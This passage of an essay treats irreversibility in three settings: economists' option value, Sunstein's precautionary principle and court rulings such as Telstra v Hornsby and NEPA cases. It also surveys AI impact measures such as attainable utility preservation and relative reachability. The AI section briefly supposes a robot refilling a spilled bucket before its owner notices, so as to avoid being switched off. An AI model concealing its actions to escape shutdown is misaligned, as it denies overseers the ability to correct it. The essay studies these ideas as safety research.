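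Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the difference between two values of information. In the forest example, news about the plant is worth 3 if the forest is still standing and nothing if it is gone, because the government can then no longer act on the news. The option value is therefore 3. They assume that the news arrives whatever the government does. Without this assumption, option value could favor felling. If the government can only find out what the timber is worth by felling some of it, preserving every tree means giving up that information.

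They also let knowledge arrive gradually over several periods, whereas earlier models assumed that all uncertainty would be resolved by the second. Partial knowledge makes the option less valuable. In the forest example, if the government has to rely on a survey that is right three times out of four, the option is worth 1.5 instead of 3. Preserving then yields 11.5, and the government should clear the forest after all.

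Their main example is a lake where people cause an irreversible loss by failing to act. Sewage feeds the algae in the lake and drives out the trout. Once people treat the sewage, the algae decline slowly because nutrients that sank to the bottom keep recirculating. The trout may never return if another species has taken their place. Building a treatment plant early preserves flexibility, so option value can favour prompt action as well as delay.

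The forest is a simple case because the government either clears it or does not. When people can choose how much to invest, and an extra unit of benefit matters less the more they already have, uncertainty does not always favour the flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility still holds in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It finds an exception when people are very unwilling to accept a lower standard of living in one period in exchange for a higher one in another. Such people may respond to an uncertain future by building up wealth now, even if that means doing something irreversible.

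### Sunstein's premium for flexibility

Sunstein turned the economists' result into a legal proposal, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face a possible irreversible loss but don't know its timing, size or likelihood should be willing to spend money or take inconvenient precautions to stay flexible. He calls what they give up an "irreversibility premium".

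Sunstein compares preserving flexibility to buying a financial option. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would lose money at today's costs, because owning the land lets her start mining if costs fall. He finds the same reasoning outside finance. People who are unsure whether they want another child may go to great lengths to keep the possibility open. Judges who decide a case on narrow grounds leave themselves more freedom in later cases, but everyone else remains uncertain about the rule in the meantime.

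The premium also gives lawyers a reason to care about irreversibility apart from the size of the harm. Sunstein considers the simpler view that a permanent harm is just a more serious one, but notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and calls for no special precautions. If permanence only made harms more serious, a rule about serious harms would already cover it. Under the option argument, an analyst who compares only average outcomes can also choose wrongly, as the government does in the main version of the forest example if it ignores what it will learn later.

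In his 2018 paper, Sunstein describes the principle as paying a premium "to freeze the status quo and to maintain flexibility" while new information comes in. Freezing the status quo usually maintains flexibility, but in the case of the lake it depends on which status quo the regulator freezes. If she leaves the sewage rules as they are, the trout disappear, so she has to change the rules to keep the lake as it is.

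### Precautions are irreversible too

The main objection to the principle is that precautions also use up options. Much environmental protection requires investments that nobody can recover. A power company that installs filters, for example, can't return them if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, describes climate policy as a balance between irreversible damage to the environment and irreversible investment in preventing it.

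In the forest example, suppose that preserving the forest forces the only sawmill to close, and that reopening it would cost 4. If the forest turns out to be worthless, clearing it in the second period now earns 2 instead of 6. Preserving then yields 4 plus the average of 12 and 2, or 11 in total, so the government should clear the forest at once. The value of the option to clear later has fallen from 3 to 1. With a reopening cost of 6, the option would be worth nothing, because the government would gain nothing by using it.

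A precaution can also create a new environmental danger. Sunstein's example is nuclear power, which can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but carries irreversible risks of its own. He concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Anthony Fisher, who helped start this line of research, accepted the point for climate policy. In a 2001 paper that Sunstein quotes, he wrote that the conditions of the problem do not determine, in the abstract, whether to invest in control sooner or wait for better information.

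Sunstein replies that regulators have to compare the losses on each side, and that a premium is worth paying only up to some amount. He thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of investing more in cutting emissions. He also cites Judge Richard Posner, who favours modest cuts now to buy the option of slowing or stopping warming more cheaply later. Because greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, even steady emissions make the problem worse, and waiting makes it more expensive to solve.

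This is a reasonable reply, but it means that irreversibility alone can't show a regulator which side to favor. She also needs estimates of the possible losses on each side and their probabilities, much as she would in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The option argument adds a correction to that analysis, which can be decisive when a precaution requires only a small sacrifice, guards against a much larger loss, and better information will arrive soon.

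Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, objects more fundamentally that the option argument misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. He prefers to justify precaution under Keynesian uncertainty, in which people have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. He interprets irreversibility in terms of incommensurability, meaning that people cannot measure losses and gains on a common scale.

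Both complaints apply to the forest calculation, which needs a probability for the plant and treats the forest as interchangeable with 12 units of revenue. A defender could reply that rough probabilities are often enough. With the original payoffs, the government should preserve the forest if it thinks the chance of the good outcome is above one in three, and it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 40 or 80 per cent. This doesn't help if an official has no basis for judging whether the chance is above one in three, or if nobody has thought of the possibility that will turn out to matter. Aldred (2013) argues that the greater the uncertainty, the less incommensurability a government needs to justify precaution, and vice versa.

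Sunstein also thinks the option argument is incomplete, because many people who mourn a lost species mean that nothing else could replace it. This irreplaceability is his second conception of irreversibility, and it does not depend on anyone learning anything.

### Options that later decision-makers may misuse

An option is valuable only if somebody will be able and willing to use it well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about human extinction. Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because people can end civilization later but can't restart it after they have died out. The post replies that people in a terrible future would be unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to think the matter through, so the option would be least useful in the situations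 that were supposed to justify keeping it.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale. If there is a 50% chance that the next government will clear the forest regardless of what it has learned, the option is worth 1.5 instead of 3, and today's government does better by clearing it now.

People may even want to give up an option. Sunstein mentions that couples have more reason to keep their freedom before marrying if divorce is difficult. But a couple may also want divorce to be difficult, because each can then safely make sacrifices that depend on the other staying.

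Governments sometimes have the same reason to bind themselves. Take the version of the forest example in which the best outcome is 20. If the next government would use the news well, leaving the decision open is worth 17, while protecting the forest permanently is worth 14. But if loggers would persuade the next government to clear the forest in any case, leaving the decision open is worth only 10, so permanent protection is better. The government then avoids the irreversible loss of the forest by making a change in the law irreversible, which a rule that favoured keeping every option open would discourage.

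### Standing in for goals nobody has stated

The designer of a household robot faces a version of the forest problem, but without a list of the owner's future wishes and the probability and value of each. AI researchers have tried to replace that list with a large set of artificial goals. The agent is then meant to avoid actions that greatly change how well it could pursue those goals.

One such method is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed. Attainable utility is how well a given goal could still be achieved from a state. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, each a rule that assigns rewards. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it estimates how well it could. In the formula that Naiff and Goel give, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

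Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and both sums run over all the extra goals.

Suppose there are two extra goals and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Breaking a vase reduces the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Taking the master key to the building leaves the first score at 10 and raises the second to 15. This gives the agent a new ability and destroys nothing, but the penalty is still 5/20, or 0.25, because the formula takes the absolute value of each change.

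An economist would normally count the key as a benefit because it gives its holder more options. Naiff and Goel see the penalty on gains as an advantage because it discourages an agent from amassing power or improving itself. The two views differ because they concern different holders of options. In the forest example, the same government keeps its options open, learns, and chooses. A robot with more options may use them to pursue a goal that its designer stated badly.

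The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues (2020), with its extra reward for remaining able to reach particular states, is closer to the economists' argument. It treats the agent as if it might receive a new task once its present one is over. Written as a penalty, following Naiff and Goel, the measure is

d_FT(s; s′) = 1 − (D / |S|) × Σ E[γ^max(N, N′)]

The sum runs over every state x in the set S. N is the smallest number of steps to reach x from the actual state s, and N′ is the smallest number from the baseline s′. As before, γ is the discount for each step and E is an average over chance. D is 1 if the present task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The value 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the task is about to end.

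Because the formula uses the larger of N and N′, the agent gets no credit for doing better than the baseline. If γ is 0.9 and a state takes five steps to reach from the baseline, the state contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even if the agent can now reach it in three. If the state is unreachable from the baseline, it contributes 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the sushi on the conveyor belt away from the person.

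Dividing by |S| represents uncertainty about the next task by giving every state the same chance of being that task. In a room full of vases, if the agent has broken k of them and there is no discounting, the relative reachability score of 1 − 2^(−k) is the probability that a task drawn at random from all the states requires at least one vase that the agent has broken. The method also assumes that the agent will learn what the next task is, because somebody will tell it.

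Both methods are limited by using inaction as their baseline. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a lake loses its trout because nobody acts. A robot that lets this happen receives no penalty, even though the people around it are losing an option. This is a sensible limit on a robot's responsibilities, but it leaves out part of what economists mean by preserving flexibility.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

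A defender of these methods might say that a designer who knows nothing about future goals should treat them all alike. The forest example can test this because its right answer is known. Suppose an agent manages the forest, and the only two possible future tasks are to have a standing forest and to have cleared land. If the agent preserves the forest, it can still do both. If it clears the forest, it can do only one, so without discounting its penalty is half the weight β.

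In the main version of the example, the two tasks are equally likely and equally important. A standing forest is worth 6 more than cleared land if the plant is useful and 6 less if it is not. With β set to 6, averaging over the possible goals gives a penalty of 3 for clearing, which equals the option value an economist would calculate.

Now let the best outcome for the forest be 6. Nobody would ever have reason to prefer the standing forest to the cleared land, so the option is worth nothing, but the penalty is still 3. Clearing gains only 2 in the first period, so the agent preserves a forest that it should have cleared. The designer could lower β to correct this, but the same β applies to every other irreversible change the agent might make. Equal weights give the right answer only if probability times importance is the same for every task. That is an assumption about what people will want,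 which the agent can't check by learning how forests grow.

It is also not obvious what treating all states alike means, because that depends on how the designer has divided the world into states. If a model records only whether a vase is whole or broken, breaking it makes half of the states unreachable. If the model has nine states for the whole vase, one for each colour the agent could paint it, and one state for a broken vase, breaking it makes nine tenths of the states unreachable. If the model instead has one state for the whole vase and nine for different arrangements of the pieces, which the agent can rearrange freely, the loss is only one tenth. The same accident therefore counts nine times as much in the second model as in the third, though the designer has stated no preference for vases.

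Random goals don't remove the problem. Suppose each goal gives every possible final state an independent random score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach n final states, the best of them has an average score of n/(n + 1). The average is 0.5 with one reachable state, about 0.67 with two, and about 0.99 with a hundred. An agent that loses one of two final states gives up far more than an agent that loses one of a hundred, whatever the lost state contains. Losing the state in which a family is alive and well counts the same as losing one in which somebody has moved a chair. Almost any owner would care which of these was lost, but the random scores give both the same expected value.

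Monitoring more features of the world doesn't settle the matter either. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to have an AI system keep billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, close to the values they would otherwise have had. The designers still have to choose features that a harmless system would leave alone.

The better defence is that the goals can be useful without being neutral. Naiff and Goel describe the insight behind attainable utility as being that high-impact actions make many different goals easier or harder to achieve. An agent that burns down a house can no longer tidy it, cook in it or find anything in it, so almost any varied set of household goals would give the agent a reason not to burn it down, even if none of them was what the owner wanted. This works for damage that interferes with many activities at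 once, but much less well for the loss of something that matters a great deal to one person and is useful for almost nothing else, such as a box of old letters. An agent that destroys the letters can still achieve nearly all the goals in the set.

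## The case that irreversibility is a judgment about what cannot be replaced

Someone who loses a box of old letters in a fire may mourn them even if she had known for years that she would never read them again. Option value does not usually explain why such a loss matters, because she was not keeping the letters in case she found a use for them later, and no future news would have changed her mind about keeping them.

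Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility, the loss of something nothing else can replace, is meant for cases like this. He calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people do not value what they have lost on the same scale as money or other goods. He writes that someone who saw a beach, a friendship and a child as different amounts of one thing would have an odd understanding of all three. He thinks this second conception best fits the extinction of species, while option value best fits climate change.

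Many people would also pay to protect things they never expect to use, such as a remote island, and economists call the value they place on these things existence value. According to Sunstein, American federal courts have insisted that agencies consider it when they assess damage to natural resources. But existence value is still a sum of money, and Sunstein argues that this leaves out part of what people mean by irreversibility.

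### Irreplaceable but not infinitely valuable

Sunstein argues that something can be irreplaceable and still have a finite price. People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species. They take some precautions for their children and not others, and they would not pay an infinite sum to keep a friend.

Infinite values would also make it impossible to choose between precautions. Suppose two species are each infinitely valuable, and an official can protect only one. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out and the second a one-in-two chance. Multiplying either chance by infinity gives infinity, so the official loses the strong reason that finite values would give her to protect the species in greater danger.

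What people will pay to protect something can differ from what would make up for losing it. A finite price for a species therefore doesn't show that the species has a substitute, though an economist might argue that whatever else the money would buy is one. A farmer who loses a sack of grain worth $30 can buy another with $30 in compensation and be where he was before. But if a man would spend at most $200 on a fireproof box for his father's letters and the letters burn, $200 would not put him back where he was, and perhaps no sum would.

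Sunstein borrows the idea from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote that "not everything is substitutable for everything else through the medium of utility". Goodin's example is a wild river, valued for its origins and history, that an artificial watercourse could not replace. Some environmental philosophers go further and hold that natural processes have value simply because they are natural. Sunstein does not insist on this view, and suggests that people who find it implausible might still agree that some losses are irreversible in a moral sense.

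The second conception gives regulators less guidance than the first. Sunstein admits that it is difficult to put into practice and doesn't imply any particular rule. Officials still have to put at least an implicit price on what they protect, and either choice may destroy something irreplaceable. For example, a hunting ban that saves a species of whale might end a village's way of life. He thinks the conception gives officials a more vivid sense of why they should not dismiss certain losses as mere costs. It also explains why an official who permits the loss of a species cannot make up for it by creating something of equal monetary value elsewhere.

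### What the wisdom tooth lacks

Sunstein gives the example of a lost wisdom tooth, which nobody takes special precautions to prevent. He also mentions the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife and a minuscule, harmless but permanent change in the global temperature. He concludes that an irreversible change deserves special precautions only if it is for the worse and reaches a certain size.

Whether something has an adequate substitute depends on what people wanted it for. A lost wisdom tooth has no substitute in a literal sense, because the dentist does not put another in its place, but few people mind because few want what a wisdom tooth provides. The loss of a front tooth is just as permanent, and people go to some trouble to replace it. Many are satisfied with an implant, since they wanted to chew and to smile without embarrassment.

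A biologist can establish that a species has died out without knowing whether anyone cared about it, but to establish that nothing could adequately replace it, she has to know what people valued about it. If irreversibility in the sense that matters includes the lack of a substitute, nobody can establish it from the physical facts alone. This is a problem for an AI designer who hopes to measure irreversibility without knowing what people value.

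### The bucket and the pool

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, made the corresponding argument about robots. A robot's fastest route to its destination is through a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts, and if the robot takes this route, it kicks the bucket into the pool. Armstrong asks whether this is reversible, and considers three things the water might be.

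| What the water is | What has to be restored | Can the robot undo the kick? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | Roughly the same amount | Yes, by dipping the bucket in the pool |
| Water mixed for an industrial purpose | The same balance of salts | Only with a lot of difficult work |
| The last bath of someone's late husband | The same molecules | No |

The kick can be physically the same in all three cases. The bucket tips over, the waters mix, and the same molecules end up in the same places. In practice, people call an action reversible if they can get back to a state close enough to the old one that they don't care about the difference, and the differences they care about vary from case to case. A measure based only on the physics of the bucket and the pool has to give all three kicks the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

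In a note added to his post, Armstrong argues that the robot should not always walk around the bucket. For nearly any action, one can imagine a set of preferences under which it does huge and irreparable harm, so a robot that avoided every such action would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and there is something to gain, and both conditions are judgments about value. Armstrong concludes that a measure of irreversibility or low impact must include some portion of human preferences.

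The argument holds only if nothing else distinguishes the three cases. Michael Cohen suggested in reply to Armstrong that attainable utility might distinguish some of them without any information about preferences. He pointed out that most goals do not depend on particular molecules. If the robot spills a mixture that many goals require, the attainable reward for each of those goals falls by roughly the amount the robot would give up to mix it again. Suppose a tenth of the robot's extra goals require the salt mixture. If remixing it lowers the reward for each of those goals by 20 points, the average loss across all the extra goals is 2 points. If remixing lowers it by 1 point, the average loss is 0.1. The penalty therefore gives more protection to a mixture that is harder to replace, as most people would want.

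This answer works for the industrial water but fails for the widow's, as it does for the box of old letters. Her water is cheap to imitate, but Cohen's method can't detect that she would not accept a replacement.

Donald Hobson tried to distinguish the cases by their consequences. In his example, the water will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salt balance is slightly wrong. The robot has one hour to act and another hour to try to reverse what it did. Hobson would compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, using only quantities that help to predict the future. Whether a reactor works would count, because so much else depends on it, but the position of one speck of dust would not. He also proposed a simpler rule, that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy.

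Hobson's rule deals rather well with a puzzle that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised in 2021. A butterfly's wingbeat may change all the weather on Earth a year later, yet nobody would call that a side effect worth preventing. People would want to prevent an AI system from deliberately sending a hurricane into a city. Filan wondered whether the two cases differ in any way except that people care about one and not the other. Under Hobson's rule, a robot may move freely when its movements are as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, but it may not make a movement that it knows will produce one. The rule therefore distinguishes the cases by what the robot can predict, without reference to anyone's wishes.

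The bath water is a harder case for Hobson's proposal, because nothing explodes when the robot replaces it and the widow's grief involves very little energy. Armstrong answered that people's idea of an acceptably similar state doesn't match any physical measure of similarity. Someone who just needs some liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while the widow would accept no change to its contents. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

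### Objective, safe and useful

Yudkowsky (2015) had noticed a similar tension before Armstrong wrote about the bucket. In *Safe impact measure*, he required an impact measure to capture changes in every variable a human might care about, so that no action could destroy a lot of value and still count as low-impact. But he also required it to avoid raising so many false alarms that every strategy looked high-impact. He described finding such a measure as an open problem.

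Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, stated the tension as a conjecture. He doubted that any impact measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. In his terms, a measure is objective if it does not depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophic plan, and useful if the AI system can still do worthwhile things. Shah believed the conjecture, but said he had neither proved it nor given an argument strong enough for everyone to accept it. He wanted anyone who proposed a new measure to explain why the conjecture didn't apply to it.

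Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to achieve together. Shah described a penalty of 2 for doing anything, when the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that acts scores −1 at best, so it never acts. That penalty is objective and safe, but it makes the agent useless. A penalty of zero is objective and lets the agent do useful work, but it prevents no catastrophe. A complete and accurate account of human values would make an agent safe and useful, but it would not be objective.

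The bucket argument gives a reason to think that all three cannot hold at once. Suppose many groups of people with different values live in physically identical worlds and give their robots the same task. An objective measure assigns each action the same score in all of these worlds. But nearly every action would be a catastrophe for some possible group. A measure that has to protect every possible group must therefore forbid nearly everything, including actions that most groups would welcome.

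This reasoning covers every possible set of values, but actual people's values are less varied. The difference matters in an exchange between Shah and Alexander Turner, whose attainable utility method prompted much of the debate. Shah said that if people had cared very much about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. He asked how a measure that contains no information about human values could permit AlphaGo in the actual world and forbid it in the imagined one.

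Turner answered that an agent can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, even if only by switching it off. A single defeat would be irreparable only for people whose goal was never to lose, and he thought human goals were not like that. Real catastrophes, in his view, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals.

Some human goals do have that form, however. A monk who breaks a forty-year vow of silence cannot restore the unbroken record by keeping quiet from then on. Such goals may be rare enough for a designer to ignore, but that is a claim about what people value. A measure that relies on this claim assumes something about people's preferences, even though it does not need a list of them. The measure's success would therefore not refute Shah's conjecture, though it might make the conjecture less important in practice.

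### Turner's demand and his reply

Turner originally wanted an impact measure to be entirely value-agnostic, one of many requirements he listed. Designers want such a measure in case they fail to teach an AI system what people value. If the measure relies on what the system has learned about values, the same mistake can undermine both the system's goal and the safeguard. Turner also thought a reliable measure of harmful impact would be as hard to build as a fully aligned system, because an agent that minimised it would already be doing what people wanted.

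In July 2020, Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. He withdrew the whole list without singling out the demand for value-agnosticism. He had come to think that an event is a big deal for someone when it changes her ability to get what she wants, not when it changes the state of the world. A bomb in a city matters because it ruins people's lives, and it would not matter in an empty desert where nobody cared. On this account, impact always depends on somebody's goals, although the penalty he gives the agent can still use randomly chosen goals.

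His 2019 reply to Armstrong already suggested this view. Attainable utility, he wrote, "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". It is meant to keep the agent from taking away people's power, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. It does not try to infer from molecules what leaving people unaffected would mean. A reasonably farsighted agent would walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it changes how well the agent could achieve most goals.

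Turner is right that the method does not need to restore a former state exactly, and a robot that spills the widow's water has not seized power over anyone. The bucket is not a serious objection if the method is only meant to prevent catastrophe, but it is one if the designer also wants to protect vases and letters. Armstrong pointed out that the robot's behaviour depends on whether the random goals include any that depend on the salt or on particular molecules. He added that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or do something equivalent, so one that always walks around it would sometimes fail at its task.

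Turner had also described a way for values to affect the penalty without anyone listing them. An agent that people switch off can no longer achieve most of its extra goals. If an action makes people more likely to switch the agent off, its attainable utilities change and the penalty rises. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid what people strongly disapprove of. This could save the bath water if the robot expects to be switched off when the widow finds the bucket empty, but not if it could refill the bucket from the pool before she noticed. Shah welcomed the effect but thought it made the method less value-agnostic. He said that if the effect were strong, he would regard the method as a way of learning values rather than an impact measure.

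### What a weight can and cannot distinguish

Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules distracted from what she took to be Armstrong's main point, that a value-agnostic measure gives the same penalty for spilling precious water as for spilling worthless water. She wrote that if attainable utility uses information about what people want, Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about, and if it doesn't, it cannot distinguish the two cases. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent but said he and Armstrong disagreed more deeply about what an impact measure needs to do.

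Krakovna offered two ways to make the distinction. The first is to adjust the penalty weight β. If the robot has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can set β low so that the robot will run straight through. The second is to give different weights to the states the agent should keep reachable, or to the goals it should remain able to achieve.

An invented example shows why adjusting β is not enough. Suppose that walking around a bucket loses the robot 1 point and that kicking over any bucket produces a loss of 0.2 on the chosen measure. If β is 3, the penalty is 0.6, and the robot kicks over both the ordinary bucket and the widow's. If β is 10, the penalty is 2, and it walks around both. No value of β makes the robot treat the two buckets differently, because β multiplies the same 0.2 for each. Now suppose β is 3 and the designer counts the loss of the widow's water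 ten times as heavily. The penalty for spilling it rises to 6, while the penalty for the ordinary bucket stays at 0.6, so the robot walks around the widow's bucket and kicks over only the ordinary one.

So β expresses how much a task matters compared with side effects in general, and the other weights express how much one side effect matters compared with another. The widow's case requires the second kind of information, which somebody has to supply or the robot has to infer. Krakovna suggested that the robot might infer preferences from the starting state, without explicit instructions, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

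In the 2021 AXRP interview, she said that a useful value-agnostic measure was probably impossible and credited the point to Shah. She also mentioned the bucket, though she wasn't sure how much she liked the example. She described research on side effects as a "minimalistic" form of value alignment that aims to capture a general rule about what people don't want instead of everything they do want. But she wasn't sure whether a measure that has to include human preferences would be any easier to build than a full account of them.

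### Some preferences but not all

Krakovna and Armstrong had already found common ground in 2019. She wrote that an impact measure can depend on human values as long as it requires less information about human preferences than learning them in general. He replied that they were then in full agreement, and that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them. The bucket example shows why some are needed, and he argued that not all are because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

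People can agree that a change is large without agreeing on whether it is good. Suppose a government considers wiping out a species of mosquito that spreads malaria. One citizen thinks this would be a triumph and another thinks it would be a crime, but both would be astonished if a robot did it while carrying out some other task. Both would also agree that moving a chair an inch is a small change. A robot could use these shared judgments to decide when to stop and ask, even without either citizen's full set of values. Sunstein similarly hopes that people can agree on which losses are morally irreversible without agreeing on why.

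The widow and her son are a harder test. The son sees the bath water as ordinary and would pour it away. A robot that protected only what people with different values all treasure would pour it away too. Such people are most likely to agree on things that nearly everyone needs, such as houses and working reactors. Irreplaceable things often matter to a few people because of a particular history, so shared judgments are most likely to miss them.

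Armstrong's reason is more convincing if the agreement is about what matters to each person. The son does not value the water, but he knows that his mother does, and he would probably agree that pouring it away would have a large impact on her. He can see this without sharing her values or knowing how she would weigh the water against an hour's delay.

A rough count suggests how much information this saves. If a house contains a thousand things, a robot could ask of each one whether anybody would mind losing it for good, which takes a thousand yes-or-no answers. Ranking the same things by how much their owner treasures them would take about 8,500 answers, even with perfectly chosen questions. The ranking would still not show how much delay or expense each thing is worth, or how losing one would change the value of the others. This saving partly answers Krakovna's doubt about whether including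 preferences makes the problem as hard as learning all of them. But somebody still has to think of asking about the bucket of water, which looks unimportant to everyone except the widow.

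## How courts and statutes decide what counts as irreversible

If a court heard a case about the widow's bucket, she could explain what was in it. Judges and officials hear from people who stand to lose something, and they have to reach a decision even though nobody has settled what irreversibility is. Their decisions give some evidence about which of the three views people rely on in practice, though much depends on the legal effect of finding a harm irreversible. Depending on the law, irreversibility may trigger extra precautions, be something an agency must disclose, be a ground for stopping a project, or be part of the definition of something no government may do.

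### A phone mast in Cheltenham

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to build a base station in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney, to improve poor mobile coverage there. Some residents and Hornsby Shire Council feared that the station's electromagnetic emissions would harm people's health, according to a case abstract from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Justice Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales decided the case, *Telstra v Hornsby*, in March 2006. His judgment is the most detailed attempt by an Australian court to turn the precautionary principle into steps that an official can follow.

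Preston held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage. (If the damage is practically certain, officials should still prevent it, but under a different principle.) Once both conditions are met, the official must treat the threat as real unless the developer shows that it doesn't exist or is negligible. There must still be objective scientific evidence of the threat, according to the summary of the ruling in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006).

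Preston listed eight factors that an official might consider when deciding whether threatened damage is "serious or irreversible". The second column of the table roughly describes the kind of knowledge needed to assess each one.

| Factor | Kind of knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| The size of the area under threat | Physical |
| The magnitude of the possible effects on nature and people | Mostly physical |
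| The perceived value of the threatened environment | Evaluative |
| When the effects would begin and how long they would last | Physical |
| How complex and interconnected the effects are | Physical |
| Whether people could manage the effects by available and acceptable means | Both |
| The level of public concern, and whether it is rational and based on evidence | Both |
| Whether people could reverse the effects, and with how much time, difficulty and expense | Physical and economic |

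Reversibility is only one of the eight factors, although the list is meant to explain the phrase "serious or irreversible". An official applying the list can therefore conclude that a permanent change to a small, little-valued patch of ground doesn't meet the threshold, even though it would if the phrase were read literally. Sunstein reached a similar conclusion from the example of the lost wisdom tooth.

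The last factor also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A polluted stream that would recover in two years for $50,000 is more reversible than one that would take sixty years and cost millions. Engineers and ecologists could estimate these figures without knowing how people value the stream, so a defender of the structural view could accept this factor, and probably four of the others. But Preston's list does not weight the factors, so an official would still have to judge whether a threat to a large wetland that would recover in thirty years is worse than a threat to a small, much-loved one that would never recover.

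Telstra won. The expected emissions were far below the limits in the Australian safety standard, so Preston found no threat of serious or irreversible damage. The first precondition was therefore not met, and the precautionary principle did not apply. The residents' fear was real, but without evidence it could not make the damage serious. The court takes public concern into account but also examines the reasons for it, which an AI system that simply adds up what people say they mind does not do.

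When the principle applies, the official need not forbid the project. Preston recommended precautions in proportion to the threat, and discussed letting a project start on a small scale and expand as monitoring reduces the uncertainty. An economist would recognise this as giving up some immediate benefit to keep later choices open. The judgment thus draws on all three views, using physical facts and perceived value to decide whether the threshold is met, and the prospect of learning more to decide what to do next.

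Other Australian courts soon took up the test. In June 2006, a South Australian court cited *Telstra* in a dispute about a coal-fired boiler. It did not reject the boiler on climate grounds, because there was no evidence that the project would probably increase overall greenhouse gas emissions. The Supreme Court of Victoria applied the same test in 2010, when VicForests, a state-owned logging business, planned to fell old-growth forest at Brown Mountain. Threatened animals such as the long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial, were thought to live there. The judge found that the threat was real enough and stopped the logging until proper wildlife surveys were done, among other conditions. Both cases depended mainly on the evidence for the threat, and much less on the meaning of "irreversible".

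### Commitments an agency has to disclose

The American National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to disclose irreversible commitments but does not forbid them. Before an agency takes a major action that significantly affects the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the consequences. The statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. The relevant text is in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section after it.

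The U.S. Forest Service's handbook for environmental reviews used "irreversible" for a loss of future options, mainly through the use of nonrenewable resources such as minerals, and "irretrievable" for production or use that people forgo for a time. If the Forest Service turns a timber stand into a ski area, the timber that would have grown there in those years is irretrievable, but the decision is reversible because the Service can close the ski area and grow trees again. Similarly, each afternoon the tennis player spends on the court is irretrievable, but he has made no irreversible change unless he has also lost the ability to work tomorrow.

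Courts often treat a commitment as irreversible well before anything happens on the ground. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in the national forests of Montana. Some of the leases let the government forbid all activity on the surface. The court held that selling these was not an irreversible commitment, since the government could still refuse permission to drill. Under the other leases, the government gave up that power, so selling them was an irreversible commitment even though no work had begun on the land. A robot that measured only the physical state of the forest would have found no difference between the two kinds of lease. A reachability measure could distinguish them only if its model included the government's legal powers.

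Spending money can have a similar effect. In a 1973 case about whether the government had to assess the environmental effects of a research programme for a new kind of nuclear reactor, a federal appeals court reasoned that once an agency has committed resources to developing a technology, the balance of costs and benefits shifts in favour of using it. Suppose an agency can choose between two power stations that would each cost $10 billion and produce the same benefits, but the second would do less environmental damage. If the agency has already spent $6 billion on the first, finishing it costs only $4 billion more. Unless the first station's extra environmental damage is worth more than $6 billion, a sensible official will now finish it. The agency could still build the second station, but that option has become much less attractive.

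In 2023, Congress narrowed the clause from commitments of "resources" to commitments of "Federal resources". Read literally, the clause no longer covers the loss of a privately owned wetland, even if a federal permit makes the loss possible. The agency still has to describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of its action, so the wetland should appear somewhere in the statement. But the agency no longer has to list it among the irreversible commitments.

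Two changes in 2025 weakened the disclosure duty further. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its common rules for environmental reviews. One of these rules had directly protected option value by generally stopping agencies from taking steps that would limit their choice of reasonable alternatives while a review was under way. Then in May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much a review needs to cover. It held that the agency reviewing an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of the additional drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Court also stressed that the Act regulates only procedure. An agency must still disclose irreversible commitments, but it has more freedom to decide how far to look for them.

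### Harm that a court cannot put right later

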